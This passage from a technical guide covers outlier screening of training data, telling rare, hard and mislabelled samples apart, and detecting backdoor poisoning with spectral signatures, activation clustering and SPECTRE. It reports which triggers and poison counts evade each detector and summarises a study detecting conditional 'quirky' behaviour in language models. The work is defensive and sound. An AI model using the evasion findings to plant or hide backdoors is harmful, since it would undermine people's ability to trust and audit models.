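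To limit the share of false alarms among the flagged samples, we can apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. We sort the $m$ p-values from lowest to highest, find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$, and flag the samples with the $k$ lowest p-values. (This $k$ is unrelated to the number of principal directions.) *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) proves that the expected share of false alarms is then at most $\alpha$, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set.

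We cannot calibrate a training set against itself in this way. If we compare each sample with the whole training set, the $k$-th most anomalous sample has a p-value of $k/m$. This is always above $\alpha k/m$, so the procedure never flags anything.

The procedure also needs a large calibration set when anomalies are rare. With $n$ trusted samples, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. For the 250 poisoned samples to pass the test by themselves at $\alpha = 10\%$, this value must be at most $0.1 \times 250/50{,}000 = 0.0005$. That requires at least 1,999 trusted samples, even if the detector separates poisoned and clean samples perfectly.

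Real detectors need more than that. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) simulated batches of 1,000 samples with five anomalies each. With 2,500 calibration samples and a detector with an AUROC of 99%, the procedure found only 18% of the anomalies on average. Knowing the exact distribution of scores for normal samples would have raised this to 44.5%.

For screening, recall at a very low false alarm rate is a more useful measure than AUROC. Hennhöfer and Preisach compared two simulated detectors that both had an AUROC of 90%, with 5% anomalies and 1,000 calibration samples. The first detector found 49.5% of the anomalies and the second found 0.02%. The first gave some of the anomalies extreme scores, whereas the second ranked most of them only moderately high.

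The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so a single unlucky set may give a higher share of false alarms. In one simulation, the expected share of false alarms exceeded the 10% target for 31% of the calibration sets. A stricter correction reduced that proportion to at most 2%, but with 1,000 calibration samples it also removed almost all the power to detect anomalies. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on the share of false alarms that hold for many thresholds at once. These bounds suit reviewers who want to look at the scores before deciding how many samples to read.

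### When the calibration set is contaminated too

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) examines the effect of anomalous calibration samples. They usually score high, which raises the p-values of any samples that score below them. The test then produces fewer false alarms than intended but misses more anomalies.

The test used CIFAR-10 with foreign images from six other collections and a target false alarm rate of 1%. The table shows detection relative to using the contaminated calibration set as it is.

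| Calibration set | False alarms, 1% contamination | False alarms, 5% contamination | Relative detection, 5% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated, unchanged | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| All anomalies removed (impossible in practice) | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.96 |
| Highest scores deleted without inspection | 1.7% | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| 50 highest scores inspected, anomalies removed | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.79 |
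| 50 random samples inspected, clean ones kept | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Contaminating 5% of the training set roughly halved the number of anomalies detected. Deleting the highest-scoring samples without reading them raised detection, but only because it also removed legitimate samples and pushed the false alarm rate well above the target. Reading the 50 highest-scoring samples and removing only the true anomalies recovered most of the loss. A clean set of 50 or fewer samples was useless at the target false alarm rate, because its smallest possible p-value is at least about 2%.

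These results suggest that a large, partly cleaned calibration set is better than a tiny clean one, but they depend on anomalies usually scoring higher than normal samples. If masked or deliberately placed anomalies score low, the false alarm rate can rise above the target. The guarantee for the cleaned set also assumes that at most $\alpha(n+1)$ samples are inspected, so inspecting 50 samples at the 1% level requires about 5,000 calibration samples.

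### The procedure, step by step

1. Remove exact duplicates, and record the source of every sample if it is known. If hundreds of near-copies remain, or most samples have no recorded source, expect groups that leave-one-out scores will miss.

2. Compute feature vectors, scale them to length 1, and group them by their given labels. Add a few dozen known anomalies, some scattered and some nearly identical to one another, to test the later steps. If a simple classifier cannot separate them from the normal samples, the features do not contain the necessary information, and no threshold will help.

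3. Draw at least 2,000 samples at random from the training set, inspect them, and keep the clean ones for calibration. Exclude them from all fitting. If a class has only a handful of calibration samples, its thresholds mean very little.

4. Fit both ordinary and robust PCA to each class, with few directions at first, and compute reconstruction errors and distances inside the subspace. If the two fits rank the samples very differently, a group has probably bent the ordinary one. If the robust fit gives many calibration samples high errors, it may have settled on the wrong group.

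5. Compute cross-fitted densities from about five principal coordinates, with each source confined to one part of the split where possible. Look at unusually dense groups as well as sparse samples. If the ranking changes a lot with a different random split or bandwidth, the density estimate is too noisy to use.

6. Check where the known anomalies rank, then remove them and refit. If the scattered ones rank high but the similar ones do not, the detector suffers from masking, and a clean result says little about coordinated poison.

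7. Choose a threshold from the review budget and the calibration scores, and estimate how many false alarms to expect. If the share of clean training samples flagged in a small random check differs clearly from the share of calibration samples flagged, the two sets are not comparable.

8. Read the flagged samples along with a random selection of unflagged ones, and record why each is unusual. If anomalies are about as common among the unflagged samples, the ranking is not helping.

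9. Remove or correct only the samples for which the inspection gave a reason, then refit and repeat. Stop when a new round finds few real anomalies. If one class or one kind of legitimate sample keeps shrinking from round to round, the procedure is removing rare data instead of bad data.

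## Whether flagged samples are hard or mislabelled

An anomaly score measures how unusual a sample's features are, while difficulty depends on how well a model performs on the sample. The two may be linked, because a model trained on only three pictures of a rare breed of cat, for example, has few similar samples to learn from. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in machine learning, notes that difficult samples often lie in the tails of the distribution.

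Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, found that samples are harder to learn when ordinary samples outnumber them. They grouped the CIFAR-10 training images by how well models trained on other images predicted their labels, then trained a network on about 400 images from each group. The worst-predicted group passed 30% accuracy after about 50 epochs (passes through the training data). On the full training set, where ordinary images vastly outnumbered this group, its accuracy was still below 20% at that point.

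But a hard sample can lie in a dense region, like the cat at dusk, and a rare sample can be easy. *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot, 2019) gives an example of rare but easy samples among handwritten digits. Ordinary networks classify 1s with serifs well, but these 1s are so uncommon that networks trained with strict privacy protection, which prevents memorisation of small groups, tend to get them wrong.

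In the six-point example, suppose the reference points at positions -4, -3 and -2 are dogs, and those at 2, 3 and 4 are cats. The table shows four new samples, all labelled "cat", with densities estimated separately for each class using a bandwidth of 0.5.

| Position | Density among cats | Density among dogs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.34 | $5\times10^{-23}$ | Typical cat |
| 6 | 0.00009 | $7\times10^{-57}$ | Rare cat |
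| 0 | 0.00009 | 0.00009 | Ambiguous |
| -3 | $5\times10^{-23}$ | 0.34 | Mislabelled dog |

The rare cat and the ambiguous animal have the same density among cats, so we need the density among dogs to distinguish them. Estimating one density for all the data gives the mislabelled dog the same density as the typical cat. If all four samples lie exactly on the first principal direction, their reconstruction errors are all zero, so these errors can't distinguish them.

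### Measures of difficulty

Most measures of difficulty come from observing models as they train.

| Measure | Definition | Value for hard samples |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the sample's label | High |
| Margin | Logit of the sample's label minus the highest other logit | Low or negative |
| Learning speed | Average probability of the sample's label over the epochs so far | Low |
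| Forgetting | Number of times the prediction goes from correct to wrong | Usually high |
| Memorisation | Fall in accuracy on the sample when it is left out of training | High |

*Less Is More in the Long Tail* (2026) warns that a sample the model never gets right can have a forgetting count of zero, the same as a sample it always gets right, because there is nothing to forget. Dataset cartography avoids relying on one number by plotting each sample by more than one measure. *Data Cartography for Detecting Memorization Hotspots and Guiding Data Interventions* (2025) adapts this method to generative models, with the average loss early in training on one axis and the frequency of forgetting on the other.

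Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the memorisation of sample $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, as

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \mid i \text{ in training}] - \Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

where $h$ is the trained model and the probabilities are over the randomness of training. If models get a picture right 95% of the time when they train on it and 10% of the time when they do not, its memorisation is 0.85. Measuring this separately for each of 50,000 samples would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100. Each network then provided evidence about every image, either as one that it had trained on or as one that it had not.

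These measures are related but not interchangeable. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.622 between a text example's final loss and how much the model forgot it during training. Some examples had a low final loss even though the model had forgotten and relearned them. Others had a high final loss because the model never learned them. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) reports that difficulty correlated weakly with memorisation after a language model had seen the texts once, but strongly after many repetitions.

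Carlini and colleagues compared five measures on four image collections:

- the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted class;
- the change in a network's output after further training on other data;
- agreement among different networks;
- the networks' average confidence;
- the strictest privacy protection under which networks still classify the image correctly.

The five methods were strongly correlated overall. Despite the paper's title, none of them estimates density or measures reconstruction error, so the correlations do not show that PCA or KDE would rank samples similarly.

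### Density compared with difficulty

Jiang and colleagues tested whether low density indicates that a sample is difficult. They measured difficulty with the consistency score, which is the average accuracy with which networks predict a sample after training on random subsets of 10% to 90% of the data that exclude it. A low score means that the other samples do not help networks predict this one. They also computed a kernel density for each image and correlated the density and score rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means that they have no consistent relation. If low density indicated difficulty, the correlations would be clearly positive.

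| Score computed from raw pixels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Density among all images | -0.064 | -0.098 |
| Density among images with the same label | -0.009 | 0.117 |
| Same-label density minus other-label density | 0.083 | 0.105 |
| Local outlier factor, sign reversed | 0.103 | 0.151 |

None of the scores was useful. Jiang and colleagues used only one bandwidth for KDE, half the average distance between images, and a narrower one might have done better. But the local outlier factor also did poorly, even though it was very local. It compared the density around each point with the density around just its three nearest neighbours.

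On features from the layer before the output, the same-label-minus-other-label score did best, followed by the local outlier factor and same-label density. Density without labels did worst. Learning speed did much better than any of these on CIFAR-10, with a peak correlation of about 0.9. Recording it during ordinary training takes almost no extra compute, whereas the consistency score requires training hundreds of networks.

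The gap was also large for finding wrong labels. Jiang and colleagues gave random labels to 25% of the CIFAR-10 training images and checked the 25% that each score ranked as most irregular. With two versions of learning speed, more than 95% of the selected images had random labels. Neither the local outlier factor on network features nor the forgetting count was competitive.

### How training can hide hard samples

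Training on a hard sample can make its features look ordinary. Feldman and Zhang trained a ResNet50 on all of CIFAR-100, kept its features fixed, and trained thousands of new output layers on random subsets. Only 38 images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks on the subsets. The fixed features had already placed most of the memorised images near others with the same label, so an output layer could classify an image correctly without having trained on it.

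Mislabelled samples are a serious problem for PCA and KDE on features from a fully trained network, because the network may have learned to place a dog labelled as a cat among the cats. Features from a network that has never trained on the suspect labels should avoid this problem. An early checkpoint may also help, but its features are likely to be less informative.

Research on unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen samples from a trained model, gives another reason not to equate position with memorisation. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) compares sets of samples that differ in how closely their features mix with those of the remaining data. Average memorisation was higher in the more mixed sets, but we would expect it to be lower if memorised samples were isolated. Within each set, individual memorisation scores ranged from 0 to 1.

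### Finding wrong predictions and wrong labels

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tested how well their 22 scores separate correct from wrong predictions on ordinary test images. Simple probability scores did best on both convolutional networks and vision transformers. One such score is the highest probability the network gives to any class. Another, GEN, is a form of entropy, which is high when the network spreads its probability over several classes.

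The 22 scores included the reconstruction errors of PCA and kernel PCA, which were among the best at detecting foreign images on vision transformers. A score can therefore be good at finding foreign images but not at finding familiar images that a network misclassifies. However, the test used new images. A network can memorise wrong labels in its training set and become confident in them, so a screener should use probabilities from early in training or from networks that did not train on the sample.

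*Truncate-Split-Contrast* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2022) tried to use PCA to find mislabelled videos. The researchers fitted a principal subspace to each class and measured how similar each video's projection was to the average projection of the videos currently judged clean. They expected the similarities to form two peaks, one for clean videos and one for mislabelled videos. With 60% of the labels replaced at random, the similarities formed only one peak, and the method kept switching most videos between "clean" and "mislabelled" from one round to the next. Selecting original features with a large average or variance over time separated the two groups better than PCA did.

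One likely reason is that PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, which are not necessarily the ones that distinguish clean from mislabelled samples. At 60% noise, the mislabelled videos also strongly influence the subspace. This experiment measured similarity inside the subspace and ignored the reconstruction error, which might still have helped identify mislabelled samples. PCA's disadvantage nearly disappeared when the wrong labels were less random. When 40% of the labels in each class were changed to one particular other class, the final classifier reached 57.0% accuracy using PCA, compared with 55.9% and 58.4% for two versions of feature selection.

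### Easy and hard questions for language models

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, studied a related problem in language models. It fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a question mentioned one set of names, such as Alice, and to follow an unreliable rule when it mentioned another set, such as Bob. It fitted anomaly detectors to easy Alice questions, then tried to distinguish hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions. A detector that treats difficulty as an anomaly would wrongly flag the hard Alice questions.

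On some datasets, hard questions produced clearly different activations (the numbers that a model computes internally) from easy ones. In one dataset, the model had to judge whether a city's population exceeded a given number, and questions about smaller cities counted as harder. In a middle layer, the first principal direction separated Alice questions from Bob questions, and the second largely separated easy from hard Alice questions. On a sentiment dataset, EleutherAI saw no separation between easy and hard questions in that layer.

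Difficulty alone may not explain the population result. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports that the correct answer was "true" for all the easy Alice questions in a comparison set and for none of the hard ones. The difference in activations could therefore partly reflect the correct answer.

No detector worked across all models and tasks. The table shows the AUROC, in per cent, averaged over the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried.

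| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86.4 | 93.2 |
| City populations | 90.9 | 49.4 |
| Sentiment | 48.8 | 52.8 |

Llama had learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on the population and sentiment tasks, so there was a difference to find on those tasks despite the low figures. Changing the detector often helped little. Results from the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across datasets and layers.

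In EleutherAI's earlier tests on Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 87.1%, but 79.6% when it used only the top principal directions, so the discarded directions contained useful information. All these figures measure how well Bob's way of answering was detected. They show that difficulty can shift a model's activations, but not that a high anomaly score identifies a hard question.

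### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that uncertainty scores, like feature-based scores, measure the wrong thing. Uncertainty scores measure how unsure the model is about which label to choose, not whether the sample came from a different distribution.

Part of their evidence on uncertainty comes from ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. Networks were unusually uncertain about these photographs, although they belong to the familiar distribution. Uncertainty scores separated them from foreign images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Networks were as uncertain about familiar images as about close-ups of striped surfaces, so the scores separated those two groups no better than chance.

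For feature-based scores, the best directions depend on which anomalies one wants to find. Li and colleagues fitted PCA to both familiar and foreign images and chose the number of directions that gave the best result, which requires examples of the anomalies. This method raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. However, the best directions for one foreign collection made detection worse on others.

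A perfect density estimate can rank anomalies worse than a wrong one. In an example from Li and colleagues, normal samples follow a bell curve centred at 0, and foreign samples follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true density of normal samples is the same at -2 and 2, although a foreign sample is far more likely to be at 2. Ranking by this density gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A wrong model centred far below 0 would rank larger values as more anomalous and reach 92.1%, the best possible result.

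The argument about foreign samples also helps to explain the results on difficulty. How unsure the model is of the label is the wrong measure for finding foreign images, but it is close to what we need for finding likely mistakes. This fits the success of probability scores and learning speed. To find a wrong label, we need to know whether another label fits the sample better, and neither reconstruction error nor density can show this without comparing classes.

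However, a score can help a reviewer even if it doesn't measure exactly the right thing, as long as the top-ranked samples contain more problems than a random selection would. The argument is strongest against deleting samples automatically.

### Telling rare, hard and mislabelled samples apart

A practical way to sort flagged samples is to train perhaps ten networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and collect each sample's predictions from the networks that did not train on it. Each sample will have three such networks on average, so training more is worthwhile if the predictions vary a lot.

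- **Probably mislabelled:** the networks confidently agree on another label, and the sample lies in a dense region of that class.
- **Probably hard:** the networks are split between the given label and one or two others. If the picture really shows several things, consider allowing several labels.
- **Probably rare:** density is low in every class, and the networks are unsure or disagree widely.

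A rare sample can also get a confident wrong prediction, so these patterns are not proof. Changing the amount of training data can help distinguish the two cases. Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy on the lowest-scoring images stayed low, and sometimes fell below chance, even when networks trained on 90% of the data. They explain that more data strengthens the common patterns, which pull ambiguous images towards the wrong class. Accuracy on mislabelled samples should stay low for the same reason, while accuracy on a rare sample should rise once the training subsets include enough of the few samples that resemble it.

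The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes another test, second-split forgetting time. The test trains a network on part of the data, continues training on the rest, and records when the network forgets each original sample. The network should forget a wrong label quickly because the new data contradict it, whereas the new data may contain little that is relevant to a rare sample.

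None of these tests can settle every case. In Feldman and Zhang's theory, a useful sample that is the only representative of its group can be statistically indistinguishable from an outlier or a mislabelled sample. For example, if the data contain only one picture of a LaPerm cat, its label can't be checked against other pictures, but a reviewer who knows cats can check it.

A picture with a wrong label may still be useful. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) lists three common responses to a wrong label: remove the sample, correct its label, or keep it as unlabelled data. The third is reasonable when the right label is unclear.

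### What deleting rare samples costs

Feldman and Zhang found that about 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. The memorised images included mislabelled ones and outliers as well as useful rare ones, so removing only valid rare images could lower accuracy more.

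In CIFAR-100, at most 1,015 training images, about 2% of the set, were memorised and each greatly improved accuracy on a particular test image. Removing them lowered overall accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images that they strongly influenced, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Most of these test images depended on only one training image.

Part of this loss may be an artefact of the benchmark, because CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates across its training and test sets. But more than 80% of the influences Feldman and Zhang found were below the level typical of near-duplicates, and most of these were between similar pictures from different sets of photographs. They warn that limiting memorisation disproportionately harms under-represented groups. Deleting those groups' few samples would have the same effect, and overall accuracy might barely change if the groups are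 small.

Jiang and colleagues improved accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, by removing the most irregular images, those with the lowest consistency scores. Most of these were mislabelled. Accuracy fell again once they had removed about 10,000 images, because they were then deleting rare but correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer wrong labels, removing the lowest-scoring images was no better than removing random ones.

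The value of unusual samples also depends on how much data there is. When Carlini and colleagues trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, typical images gave better results than atypical ones in small subsets, but atypical images did better once the subsets exceeded about 20,000 images. According to *Investigating the Impact of Hard Samples on Accuracy Reveals In-class Data Imbalance* (2024), accuracy on hard samples improves most when the training set includes more of them.

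Before deleting a large group of flagged samples, it is worth training one set of networks without them and another without the same number of random samples from the same classes. The comparison should use test labels that people have checked and include accuracy on known rare groups. If the networks trained without the flagged samples are less accurate, those samples should stay in the training set until someone has reviewed each one.

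## Finding poisoned samples: measured successes and failures

An attacker who plants a backdoor usually needs dozens or hundreds of samples that train the network to link the same trigger to the same label. Because these samples tend to resemble one another, reconstruction errors and density scores can miss them, as happened with the three copies of (3, 2), but a detector that looks for groups can find them. Such detectors have found every poisoned sample in some experiments and none in others.

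### Why backdoor samples form a group

Suppose an attacker adds a small patch to 250 pictures of trucks and labels them "deer". A network trained on these pictures learns to classify them as deer using the patch and the features of a truck, whereas it recognizes real deer by features such as legs and antlers.

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Chen, Carvalho and colleagues looked for a difference between clean and poisoned samples in the feature vectors of the last hidden layer. They poisoned datasets of handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. When they plotted a poisoned class along its first three principal components, the clean and poisoned samples formed two distinct clusters. An unpoisoned class of reviews did not split this way.

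Poisoned samples can still be detectable in a varied class. In one test, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. The poisoned images lay close to the genuine 4s, 5s and 6s, while the 7s, 8s and 9s were much less separated from one another. Training had required the network to separate the merged digits from the other digits, but not from one another.

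A large enough group of poisoned samples can turn the first principal direction towards itself, which keeps the group's reconstruction errors small. The poisoned samples then project strongly onto that direction, so a backdoor detector can flag the samples with the largest projections instead of those with the largest reconstruction errors.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this idea into a procedure:

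1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Collect the feature vectors $z_i$ of all samples with a given label, and subtract their mean $\mu$.
3. Find the first principal direction $v$. This is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred vectors.
4. Give each sample the spectral score $\tau_i = (v^\top(z_i-\mu))^2$.
5. Remove the $1.5m$ samples with the highest scores, where $m$ is an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples. Do the same for every other label.
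6. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

This is PCA with a single direction, and it does not use KDE. The fifth step requires guessing how many samples are poisoned. With $m = 250$, the procedure removes 375 samples from each class, so at least 125 of those removed from the poisoned class are clean. In a dataset with ten classes, it removes 3,750 samples to catch 250 poisoned ones.

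Tran and colleagues also prove when the scores will separate the two groups. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class, $\Delta$ the distance between the clean mean and the poisoned mean, and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. It is enough that

$$\Delta^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Some threshold then has less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean samples above it and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned samples below it. If an attacker adds 250 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, $\varepsilon$ is 4.8%, and the means must be at least 11 standard deviations apart. With 25 poisoned images, the means must be at least 35 standard deviations apart. Even when the condition holds, as many as 238 clean images could exceed the threshold, so nearly half of the flagged images might be clean.

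The method can work even when the condition isn't met, since the proof covers the worst case. But the formula shows two weaknesses. Smaller groups have to be further away, and $\sigma$ depends on the direction in which the class varies most, even if the poison differs in a direction where the class hardly varies.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested the procedure on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Each trigger was a single pixel, a small X or a small L, with varying colours and positions. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. The table shows five of the 16 settings in their main results. Attack success is the percentage of test images with the trigger that the network assigns to the target class.

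| Target class | Poisoned images | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Same test, clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2 | 57 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8 | 7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3 | 24 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Deer | 250 | 99.3 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

No poison remained in nine of the 16 settings. In all 16, retraining brought the attack success rate to within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained without poison. The most poison, 57 images, remained in the setting with the weakest backdoor, but this was too little to plant the backdoor again. The share of poison removed is therefore an imperfect measure of whether a defence has worked.

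The singular values show how strongly the poison influenced the features. When Tran and colleagues added pictures of cars with the trigger to the "cat" class, the largest singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into one class of pets, leaving no poison in that class in any of the eight settings they report.

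The same calculation on raw pixels failed, even when Tran and colleagues switched off the random flips and shifts that would have moved the trigger. A one-pixel trigger changes only one of an image's 1,024 pixels, while ordinary pictures of birds differ in background, lighting and pose, so the distance $\Delta$ is tiny compared with $\sigma$. Training increases the distance in the network's features, because the trigger predicts the label and the network learns to amplify it. The lengths of the feature vectors overlapped a lot between poisoned and clean images, and separated them less well than the spectral scores did.

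### Activation clustering

The detector that Chen and colleagues built on their observation first reduces the feature vectors of each class to ten coordinates by independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions along which the data vary independently of one another. They also tried PCA for this step but found it less effective. The k-means algorithm then divides the samples into two clusters, assigning each to the nearer cluster mean. The final detector uses neither PCA nor KDE.

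Since k-means produces two clusters whether or not there is any poison, Chen and colleagues tried three ways of deciding whether one of them is poisoned:

- **Size.** Clean classes split somewhere between evenly and 70 to 30. In poisoned classes, the smaller cluster was about as large as the poisoned share.
- **Fit.** The silhouette score measures how well two clusters describe the data. It was usually higher for poisoned classes, but the ranges overlapped.
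- **Retraining.** A network trained without the suspect cluster classifies the samples in it. If it assigns most of them to some other class, the cluster is probably poisoned. This was the most reliable test, but it requires another training run.

Chen and colleagues report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. With 10% of each digit class poisoned, the F1 score was 99.96% on network features but only 15.8% on raw pixels. The method sorted every traffic sign and film review correctly. The backdoored reviews were positive reviews that had been labelled negative and ended with the signature "travelerthehorse".

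Clustering helps a human reviewer, who can inspect the members of a cluster together. The average image of a poisoned cluster shows the trigger, and a list of common words in a poisoned cluster of reviews includes the odd signature. But the poisoned share in these experiments was at least 10%, so they provide little evidence about attacks that succeed with a few per cent. On the traffic signs, Chen and colleagues could not plant a backdoor with less than 10%.

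### Whitening: the nine-point example

Both methods can fail if the clean samples vary more than the poisoned samples differ from them. In the example with six clean points and three copies of (3, 2), the first principal direction of all nine points still runs nearly along the x-axis. The middle column of the table gives the spectral scores.

| Point | Spectral score | Spectral score after whitening |
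|---|---|---|
| (-4, 0.1) | 25.2 | 0.4 |
| (-3, -0.2) | 16.7 | 2.2 |
| (-2, 0.1) | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| (4, 0.1) | 8.2 | 0.6 |
| Each copy of (3, 2) | 4.8 | 200.9 |
| (3, -0.2) | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| (2, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Removing the four highest-scoring points would delete four clean points and leave all the poison.

Whitening rescales the data so that the clean samples have a variance of 1 in every direction:

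$$\tilde z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(z-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the clean samples. In the example, whitening divides the x-coordinate by 3.11 and the y-coordinate by 0.141. Each copy of (3, 2) then lies 14 standard deviations out along the y-axis, while clean points lie at most 1.4 out. The leading direction turns to within four degrees of that axis. Before whitening, $\Delta^2$ is 13, but the separation condition requires at least 174. After whitening, $\Delta^2$ is 201, which exceeds the required 18.

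Nobody knows in advance which samples are clean. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) points out that whitening with the covariance of the whole contaminated set makes all directions equivalent, so PCA is as likely to pick any other direction as the one with the poison. In the nine-point example, each copy of (3, 2) would have a squared length of 1.97, less than the 3.03 of the clean point (-4, 0.1). A robust covariance estimate, such as the minimum covariance determinant, avoids this problem.

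### SPECTRE

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) uses robust whitening to detect poisoned samples. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class, too few to estimate a robust covariance for the 4,096 features used, so the method first reduces the data to $k$ directions with ordinary PCA. It then robustly estimates the mean and covariance of the clean data, uses them to whiten all the samples, and scores each one.

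Their score is a compromise between two simpler ones. The squared length of a whitened vector counts all directions equally, and the squared projection counts only the leading one. Hayase and colleagues instead use

$$\tau(\tilde z) = \frac{\tilde z^\top Q\,\tilde z}{\operatorname{tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert - 1}\right)$$

where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the whitened samples, measured around the robust mean. At $\alpha = 0$, the score is the squared length divided by $k$, and as $\alpha$ grows, it approaches the squared projection. They use $\alpha = 4$. In one test with 500 poisoned images, the squared projection left 118 of them in the data, while $\alpha = 4$ left none.

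Hayase and colleagues compared the detectors on pictures of trucks labelled "deer". One trigger was a single coloured pixel and the other was a faint wave pattern across the whole picture. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent. The last three columns give the rate after retraining.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
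| Pixel | 500 | 94.2 | 0.4 | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| Pixel | 250 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 0.1 |
| Pixel | 125 | 62.7 | 83.4 | 84.2 | 0.0 |
| Wave | 500 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 98.7 | 0.4 |
| Wave | 250 | 96.1 | 96.8 | 93.3 | 0.1 |

Spectral signatures worked in only one of these five settings. With 125 poisoned images, the method made the backdoor stronger because it removed clean deer images and left the poisoned ones. The clustering method did badly even though Hayase and colleagues specified which of the two clusters to remove samples from.

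Spectral signatures performed much worse in these results than in those of Tran and colleagues, who removed most of the poison even with 250 images. The two groups used the same data set and nearly the same network, so the method's success seems to depend on the trigger, the pair of classes or the layer. Tran and colleagues report results for the layer where their method removed the most poison on average, but a screener cannot identify that layer without knowing which samples are poisoned.

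Hayase and colleagues also measured how much the whitening contributes. The figures are the numbers of poisoned images removed.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary covariance | Robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| Pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| Pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Wave | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |

Ordinary whitening helped more than the theoretical argument suggests, but it missed over half of the poison in the last two rows.

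SPECTRE's results also depend on $k$, the number of directions. With $k$ fixed at 20, SPECTRE removed 76.5% of the poison on average but none in the worst case. Hayase and colleagues therefore try many values and keep the one that gives the highest average score after whitening with the covariance of the remaining samples. This raised the average to 98.2% and the worst case to 87.1%. The same calculation identified the poisoned class whenever the backdoor's success rate was above 33%. As with spectral signatures, the user has to supply an estimate of the amount of poison, and these experiments used the true amount.

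*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on distilled data sets, small synthetic sets that stand in for much larger ones during training. SPECTRE detected the backdoored samples in some of these sets but could not separate them from clean samples on CIFAR-10. Spectral signatures failed to detect the attack.

### Poisons with labels that look correct

A truck labelled "deer" is easy to spot on inspection, so a label-consistent attack uses real pictures of deer instead. The attacker alters them to make them harder to classify and adds a patch to the corners. Because the altered deer are a poor guide to the label, the network learns to rely on the patch. Hayase and colleagues tested several versions of this attack. In the table, "pixel changes" are small alterations to the whole image, and "blending" uses a generative network to mix the deer with another class. The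 last three columns give the number of poisoned images removed.

| Alteration | Poisoned images | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes | 250 | 250 | 140 | 250 |
| Pixel changes | 125 | 1 | 17 | 125 |
| Pixel changes | 62 | 0 | 5 | 62 |
| Blending | 250 | 47 | 78 | 250 |
| Blending | 125 | 28 | 20 | 125 |

SPECTRE found all the poisoned images in each of these tests, so a correct-looking label alone does not defeat a detector that uses PCA. However, these images share a visible patch that the network learns to respond to.

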